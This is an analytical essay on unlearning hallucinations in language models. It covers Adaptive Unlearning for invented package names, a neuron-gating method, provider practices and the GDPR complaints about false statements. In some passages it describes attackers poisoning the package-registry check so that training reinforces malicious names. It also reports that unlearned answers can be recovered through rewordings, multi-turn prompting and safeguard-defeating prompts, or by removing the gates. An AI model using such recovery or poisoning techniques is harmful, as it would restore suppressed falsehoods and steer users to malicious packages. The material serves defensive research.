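One example tracks the model's response to a request for a fast web framework. At first, the model favoured two invented packages, wsgi and asgi. During training, their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of uvicorn and wsgiref rose from almost nothing to near certainty. The training had taught the model to suggest packages that exist, but only uvicorn fits the request well, since wsgiref is a basic tool that comes with Python and is poorly suited to high performance.

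### Did the model pay for it elsewhere?

The researchers tested two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, on 40 new requests. They asked each model which packages its code required and which others would be useful, and measured the share of named packages that were missing from PyPI. They also averaged each model's scores on four sets of programming problems. The last three columns give the KL divergence from the original model for three kinds of reply.

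| Model and method | Invented packages | Coding average | Change in code | Change in following instructions | Change in package suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 21.23% | 66.98 | – | – | – |
| 7B, gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.153 |
| 7B, negative preference optimization | 14.17% | 66.07 | 0.019 | 0.357 | 0.779 |
| 7B, Partial Model Collapse | 11.84% | 51.65 | 0.006 | 0.182 | 0.362 |
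| 7B, Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 0.080 | 0.991 | 1.421 |
| 16B, original | 27.75% | 77.40 | – | – | – |
| 16B, gradient ascent | 13.75% | 77.35 | 0.030 | 0.324 | 1.603 |
| 16B, negative preference optimization | 17.58% | 76.17 | 0.030 | 0.269 | 1.247 |
| 16B, Partial Model Collapse | 16.66% | 67.82 | 0.052 | 0.300 | 0.868 |
| 16B, Adaptive Unlearning | 6.13% | 73.17 | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.678 |

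Both models invented the fewest packages after Adaptive Unlearning. The number of invented names per 1,000 fell from 212 to about 26 in the 7B model and from 278 to about 61 in the 16B model.

The tests detected no serious damage to the 7B model's coding ability. Its average score rose, but this doesn't show that it became a better programmer. Most of the gain came from HumanEval, where it solved about 11 more of the 164 problems, and its score on the strictest version of another test, MBPP, fell by 2.9 points. The 16B model did lose ability, dropping 4.2 points on average and 7.9 on HumanEval. The researchers suggest that it was harder to change without side effects because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, but they didn't test this.

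Partial Model Collapse alone lowered the 7B model's score by more than 15 points, even though the model's probabilities for code had hardly changed. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a model still works.

Gradient ascent did better on the 7B model than its earlier results suggest. It removed two-thirds of the invented packages with no measurable loss in coding and very little change elsewhere. It also had less training than Adaptive Unlearning, with 10 passes over a single batch of answers. Adaptive Unlearning had up to 10 batches with 20 passes each, and its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was five times higher. For some runs, including those with Adaptive Unlearning, the researchers reported results from the best-performing saved version of the model. The unequal training and the use of the best saved version could both make the gap between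 the methods look larger than it is.

The change in how the 7B model responds to instructions is more worrying. A KL divergence of 0.99 means that the new model gives its own replies, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability the original model gives them. The change could be harmless, since a model can reword its replies without becoming less helpful, but nobody tested how well the new model follows instructions.

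*LLM Ghostbusters* argues that Adaptive Unlearning's changes are well targeted because package suggestions changed about 18 times as much as ordinary code. But the same ratio was about 49 for gradient ascent, 41 for negative preference optimization and 60 for Partial Model Collapse. Adaptive Unlearning's changes to the 7B model were therefore the least targeted of the four, although they removed the most invented packages.

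### How much did the collapse contribute?

To test the method's two main parts separately, the researchers trained some versions of the model by only reinforcing real package names and others by only suppressing invented ones.

| Version | 7B, invented packages | 7B, coding average | 16B, invented packages | 16B, coding average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
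| reinforcement only | 12.06% | 68.12 | 24.08% | 63.95 |
| suppression only | 12.42% | 68.70 | 7.11% | 61.97 |
| both | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

In the 7B model, suppression and reinforcement worked about equally well alone and much better together. In the 16B model, reinforcement alone barely reduced the rate of invented packages. Adding it to suppression lowered that rate by only one more point but raised the coding average by 11 points. The collapse may therefore have been more useful for limiting damage to coding ability than for removing invented names.

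Differences in training make this comparison less certain. The 7B model with both parts had a learning rate five times that of the single-part versions, and its reported checkpoint came from later in training, so some of its advantage may come from this extra training. The 16B version with suppression alone had a higher learning rate than the full method, which might explain part of its large drop in coding performance.

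Other experiments supported the inner loop and the rewordings. With one pass over each batch of answers, the 7B model's rate stayed at 13.8%. It fell to 4.0% with 14 passes but rose to 5.7% with 20. Rewording showed a similar pattern, with a rate of 10.7% without rewording (another passage gives 12.7%), 3.9% with six rewordings and 6.3% with ten. The paper gives no margins of error, so the differences between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance. The researchers also compared different numbers of rewordings using requests outside the training set. If these were the same 40 requests used for the final test, the final result is slightly optimistic.

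### Twenty tasks in forty versions

The researchers chose the 20 training requests from those for which the original model had suggested both real and invented packages, and they looked for ones that produced many inventions, so the requests are not typical programming questions. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that coding models invented packages at rates of 0–10% on routine tasks and 40–73% on requests written as bait. The 88% reduction on difficult requests might not carry over to routine ones, where there are fewer inventions to remove.

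The test requests also covered the same 20 tasks. ChatGPT wrote two new versions of each, and the model had already practised on up to six other versions that needed the same packages, so the test measures whether the improvement holds when the tasks are reworded. One task was to write code that sends messages through Slack, a workplace chat service. A model could learn the right package for that task and still invent one when someone asks for weather data.

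A better test would take fairly little extra work, since the 20 requests come from Spracklen and colleagues' public collection of thousands. The researchers could test the trained models on a random sample of the rest. The experiment covered only Python and two models from one family, so they could also include JavaScript and models from other companies.

The experiment also doesn't measure how useful or varied the suggestions are. A model that answered every request with pandas, a popular package for handling data, would have an invention rate of zero. The collapse could push a model in that direction, because it reinforces only the real packages that appear in the sampled answers. A specialised package with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has only a 23% chance of appearing in at least one of five. Rare but useful packages might therefore disappear along with the invented ones.

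Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, propose a measure that would detect such a loss. For each request, they build a reference set of real packages whose descriptions resemble that of the package behind the request. Their score is

utility = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of suggested packages that belong to the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the model suggests. A model that suggests nothing, or always suggests pandas, will usually score close to zero. They found that reducing the number of invented packages doesn't necessarily keep the suggestions useful.

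### When the registry gives the wrong label

The registry check fails if an attacker registers an invented name before the check runs. The program then labels the name as real, and training makes the model more likely to suggest it. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning and warns that nothing in the training loop would reveal it. If 1% of invented names were already registered, roughly the six-month share in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a training run that found 300 invented names would reinforce about three.

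A developer can reduce this risk by using an older copy of the registry, but the program will then misclassify newer real packages as invented. The researchers recommend auditing the copy for malicious registrations, which takes more work than a lookup.

Some package names are wrong even though no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four example names from Raj and Sahu's paper and found that all of them belong to real packages. For instance, a model might suggest "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. That package exists, but it formats plain-text tables, and the programmer needs tabula-py. Adaptive Unlearning would reinforce "tabula" even though it is the wrong package for the task.

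This may be common, since Schipper reports that half of the invented packages that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged already existed on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes. The detector therefore has a second stage that classifies each package by its name and registry details. Adaptive Unlearning could use such a classifier to label its training examples, but the classifier's errors would then enter the training.

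The lookup can also reject correct answers. Python includes modules such as os and json, which need no installation and may not appear in the registry. Djire and colleagues found that counting such modules as inventions raised measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. *LLM Ghostbusters* mentions a lookup in PyPI but no separate list of these modules. If the program counted them as inventions, part of the measured improvement could come from the model no longer listing them.

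Developers might want to share their lists of invented names so that others can unlearn them too, but attackers could use the same lists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* describes an accidental test of this risk, in which a list of names that all five tested models invented was public for about six months. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names were registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. This is mildly reassuring, but the test could reliably detect only a very large increase in the registration rate, from 1% to about 10.5%.

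### Changing the model or checking its suggestions

Developers can also block invented packages without retraining the model. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them. Another option is to give the model information from the package registry before it answers. Djire and colleagues tried this with eight small models and four programming languages, and it reduced the rate of invented packages in 18 of the 32 combinations.

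*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) edits the model to keep real package names in an answer and avoid invented ones. *LLM Ghostbusters* compares Adaptive Unlearning only with other unlearning methods, so it's unclear whether that method works better than model editing or a check during writing.

Its researchers see unlearning as an addition to such checks. An unlearned model needs no connection to the registry and adds no delay, but it still invents some names. A lookup just before installation would catch those names unless someone had registered them. If an attacker later registers an invented name, it will pass the lookup, but a model that has already unlearned the name should be less likely to suggest it.

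## Has unlearning been used on hallucinations in deployed systems, and does it last?

The OpenAI and Anthropic documents discussed here don't report any unlearning of hallucinated content in a live product. Unlearning lasts only partly in laboratory tests, where researchers have recovered much of the information it was supposed to remove.

*LLM Ghostbusters* calls Adaptive Unlearning a "post-deployment" method, but this only means that it starts from a finished model. The researchers edited two downloadable coding models in a laboratory and didn't test the method in a live product. They want developers to be able to keep refining a model as users report new hallucinations, at a pace that fits the release schedule.

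A company could have used unlearning without announcing it. What providers do describe is abstaining, searching the web and blocking some answers.

### What providers do instead

A model that declines questions it would probably get wrong will hallucinate less, but this habit can weaken from one release to the next. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), that model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that both had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Abstaining also requires a model to act on its doubts. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), that model confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

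Letting a model search the web lowers its hallucination rate without changing the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) reports hallucination rates for gpt-5-thinking on three sets of questions that call for long answers, with each claim checked separately. The rates were 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% without browsing, and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it. If the search is switched off or finds nothing useful, the model again relies only on what it learned in training.

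OpenAI also blocks some information about named people. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page, explains how people can ask for information about themselves to stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. They must supply links to the chats, reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs accuracy against the public interest and other factors, but it can't independently investigate disputed facts. The page doesn't mention changing the model. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says the company considers correction requests based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

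In late 2024, one such block made ChatGPT stop with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI fixed this, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused the error. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained about ChatGPT's false statements and settled with OpenAI out of court.

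Willison (2024) noted that the error occurred only in the ChatGPT apps, not in OpenAI's API. The block must therefore have been outside the model, which could still write the names.

### Two complaints about false statements

European privacy law may decide whether blocking is enough. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birthday for a public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person.

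According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those with Schrems's name, but that would also block all other information about him.

The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. The complaint asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results.

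OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search. The group accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began looking people up. But the group objects that the false information may still be inside the model, and argues that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users.

Ireland's data protection authority is now handling both cases. noyb listed the first as pending in late 2025 (*C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*) and still listed the second as pending in November 2026.

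The complaints are right that a filter doesn't change what a model has learned. Yoon and colleagues write that filters in general control what users see but leave the model's weights (its internal numbers) unchanged. The same model could repeat the story about Holmen in a product with no filter or search.

It's less clear that there is anything to delete. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen point out that a hallucination is new information, not a copy of an error in the training data. They also think that whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

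According to the complaint, Holmen can't be sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. But as with DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday, the false story may not come from any document that could be left out of the training data, and a retrained model might generate a different false accusation. Fine-tuning the model against the story is a more realistic demand, though it would suppress the story rather than delete it.

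### Too much unlearning or too little

If OpenAI fine-tuned a model to unlearn the story about Holmen, strong unlearning could damage the model's ability to answer other questions. But if the unlearning were too weak, the model might replace the murders with another false claim, such as a conviction for fraud. *LLM Ghostbusters* credits Tan and colleagues with describing this dilemma.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* reports results on TOFU, the test about invented authors, and scores each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting and on usefulness for other questions. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored 0.93 on forgetting but 0.00 on usefulness. Negative preference optimization with the same penalty scored 0.71 on forgetting and 0.52 on usefulness.

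The second half applies when a model never learned the right answer. For example, it might give the wrong year 1913 a probability of 60%, other wrong years 38% and "I'm not sure" 2%. If unlearning removes only 1913, the model will state another wrong year 95% of the time.

Tan and colleagues address this by training the model to give a safe reply, such as "I'm not sure", in place of the removed answer. This directly raises the 2%, giving the model a better alternative to inventing another year.

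It is difficult to limit the refusals to the questions the model is supposed to refuse. In the TOFU comparison, a model trained to say "I don't know" about 1% of the authors scored 0.67 on usefulness. Usefulness fell to 0.00 with 5% of the authors and was 0.06 with 10%, probably because the model had begun to refuse nearly everything. Ordinary training on the retain set didn't prevent this. In a related test, a variant with an extra term to preserve other answers kept usefulness above 0.6 at both 5% and 10%.

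A refusal is still better than an invented answer for someone who wants fewer hallucinations. But after unlearning, the developer has to check how often the model invents a new answer to the targeted questions and how often it refuses questions it used to answer correctly.

### Why unlearned answers come back

Unlearned answers can return even when nobody is trying to recover them. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly unlearned information reappeared after a little further fine-tuning, or after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory.

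Rounding probably causes the second effect. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and quantization then rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, so the edit disappears. Methods that protect a model's other abilities by making very small changes may therefore be the easiest to undo this way.

Further training can undo an edit in a different way. If unlearning has only made an answer improbable, the model may still have most of what it needs to produce that answer, and a few examples can make it probable again. The new training data may also contain the falsehood. Unlearning the year 1913 doesn't remove the twelve generated pages that give that date, and a developer who collects them again and trains on them will teach the model the same error. The unlearning also won't carry over to a new model trained from scratch on those pages.

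### From unsupported words to neurons

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, published in November 2026, tries to find the parts of a network that produce unsupported statements and reduce their effect. It does not change the original weights.

The method first picks 512 questions that are likely to cause hallucinations, because the model is unsure how to begin its answer or because a search finds little clear evidence. The model answers each question once. Every token in the answers then gets a score:

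h = σ(a × (1 − support) + b × (1 − consensus) − c)

Support is a separate model's estimate of how well the retrieved evidence backs up the words around the token. Consensus is the average probability the model gives the token over eight runs, each with some of its units randomly switched off. a, b and c are settings, and σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. Tokens that score at least 0.6 count as hallucinated. If the model writes that a bridge opened in 1913 and the evidence doesn't mention that year, the tokens in "1913" should score high and those in "the bridge opened in" should score low.

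The next step traces those tokens to neurons, the small units that make up much of each layer in the network. For each neuron, the method adds up

h × w × |activity × gradient|

over the hallucinated tokens. The gradient measures how strongly the token's probability responds to a small change in the neuron's activity. The weight w is larger where the model's attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens, which the researchers associate with overconfidence. The 1% of neurons with the highest totals in each layer become the targets.

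Each target neuron gets a gate γ between 0 and 1:

new activity = old activity × (1 − γ)

A gate of 0 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a gate of 1 silences it. Training adjusts the gates to make the hallucinated tokens less probable, with a KL penalty for changing the model's ordinary answers and another penalty for using the gates too much. Lowering a token's probability like this is gradient ascent, which normally has no stopping point. Here the damage is limited because the gates can silence at most 1% of the neurons.

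A falsehood that the model states confidently is harder to catch because its consensus is high, so the method has to rely on the evidence alone. The questions it chose still covered 73% of the confident unsupported passages in the training material, compared with 42% for randomly chosen questions.

### Its scores on TOFU

The researchers averaged forgetting and usefulness into one TOFU score. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, their method scored 0.788 and the best alternative scored 0.720. The averages for the larger tasks were as follows.

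| Method | Forget 5% of authors | Forget 10% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-Guided Unlearning | 0.722 | 0.770 |
| the same gates on randomly chosen neurons | 0.676 | 0.720 |
| RapidUn, which reweights parameters | 0.643 | 0.714 |
| negative preference optimization with ordinary training | 0.619 | 0.666 |
| gradient ascent with ordinary training | 0.439 | 0.747 |
| training to say "I don't know" | 0.398 | 0.409 |

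Gates on random neurons beat every competing method at 5% and all but one at 10%. Choosing neurons by tracing the hallucinations added about 0.05. Much of the advantage must therefore come from using gates with a KL penalty rather than from which neurons are gated.

The evidence that the chosen neurons matter is better. When the researchers restored these neurons' original activity, 62.8% of the unwanted behaviour returned, compared with 8.7% when they restored the same number of other neurons. But the choice of neurons isn't very stable. By the paper's overlap figures, two runs with different random seeds shared only about 60% of their target neurons. One of the paper's graphs also shows hallucinated tokens depending on fewer neurons, but the researchers built that pattern into the simulated data behind it.

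TOFU is an awkward test for this method. The method uses the original answers about the invented authors as evidence, so it should flag details the model gets wrong, but the model scores well on TOFU when it stops giving correct ones. If gating the neurons behind the wrong details also removes the correct ones, those neurons probably hold information about the author in general. A developer who used the method to remove a wrong birthday might then also remove correct facts about the same person.

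Another result is hard to explain. In a mixed pool where 5% of the questions were TOFU targets, the method chose 512 questions without access to labels marking the targets, yet 64% of its choices, about 328, were targets. Since 5% of TOFU's 4,000 questions is only 200, the pool must have been larger or included other material. TOFU's fictional authors to forget and to keep were also invented in the same way, and nothing about the questions should reveal which group an author belongs to.

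### Did it measure hallucination?

The paper reports a drop in hallucination rate from 27.1% to 11.8%, but only as a side result. The rate is the share of tokens or short passages that the evidence doesn't support. When a fifth of the evidence was contradictory or out of date, the rate fell only to 14.5%. One model marked the hallucinations for training and a different one judged the result, so the method wasn't graded with its own detector.

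The reduction is promising, but the paper doesn't give the rate for competing methods or the number of supported claims before and after. As with Mistral's biographies, a model can lower its rate by writing less.

After Hallucination-Guided Unlearning, the model refused 19.1% of the questions it was meant to forget, compared with 38.4% after negative preference optimization. The researchers present the lower rate as an advantage, and the model also refused fewer harmless questions (3.4% instead of 9.8%). But it answered about four-fifths of the targeted questions, giving either the old answer or a new one. The hallucination rate doesn't show how many of the new answers were fabrications, and the paper doesn't report that number.

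### Does the edit survive?

The unlearning survived quantization fairly well, perhaps because large changes to a few neurons are harder to round away than small changes to many weights. When the researchers trained the gates on a model with 16-bit weights and then reduced it to 4 bits, the TOFU average for 10% of the authors fell from 0.770 to 0.748. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, the model scored 52.6% before unlearning, 24.4% after it and 26.8% after quantization. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so there is no clear sign that the knowledge returned. Training the gates after quantization worked slightly better.

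Deliberate attempts to recover the answers were more successful. The table compares the method with negative preference optimization plus a KL penalty.

| Test | Hallucination-Guided Unlearning | Negative preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| recovered by rewording the question | 27.8% | 39.6% |
| recovered over several turns of conversation | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| recovered by prompts designed to defeat safeguards | 38.4% | 53.6% |
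| recovered by changing the sampling temperature | 33.5% | 47.1% |
| training steps until 90% had returned | 820 | 290 |

The percentages are worst cases, but 27.8% is still a lot to recover just by rewording a question, which a user can do without attacking the model. The last row comes from training the edited models again on at most 50 examples. The gates slowed the return of the old answers by a factor of nearly three but didn't prevent it.

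The gates also don't erase anything by themselves. The original weights stay the same, so anyone who can remove the gates gets the original model back. This hardly matters if users can reach the model only through a company's website, but it matters if they can download it, unless the developer first builds the gates into the weights.

### Editing a model or checking package names

Developers have an option for dealing with invented software packages that they don't have for biographies, because a complete list of real package names exists. *LLM Ghostbusters* lists several countermeasures by other researchers, including editing a small part of the model (*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*) and constraining the text while the model writes it (*PackMonitor*).

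Like Adaptive Unlearning, editing changes the model's weights, so the improvement is part of the model itself. Both could lose their effect after quantization or further training, so a developer would have to test the edited model again after each of these. Editing may suit a known error, such as one model's repeated recommendation of quickplot for drawing graphs, while Adaptive Unlearning is meant for errors that nobody has listed yet.

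A check that runs while the model generates text can stop it before it finishes a package name if no name on a list of real packages starts that way. The check doesn't depend on the model's weights, so quantizing or retraining the model doesn't weaken it. However, someone has to install the check wherever the model runs and keep the list up to date. A downloaded copy of the model without the check will invent packages as often as before.

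Checking package names can also replace one error with another, as weak unlearning can. A model that isn't allowed to write quickplot may instead name a real package that does a different job. A fair comparison would test name checking and model editing on the same models and requests, repeat the test after quantization and a round of ordinary fine-tuning, and count wrong packages as well as invented ones.
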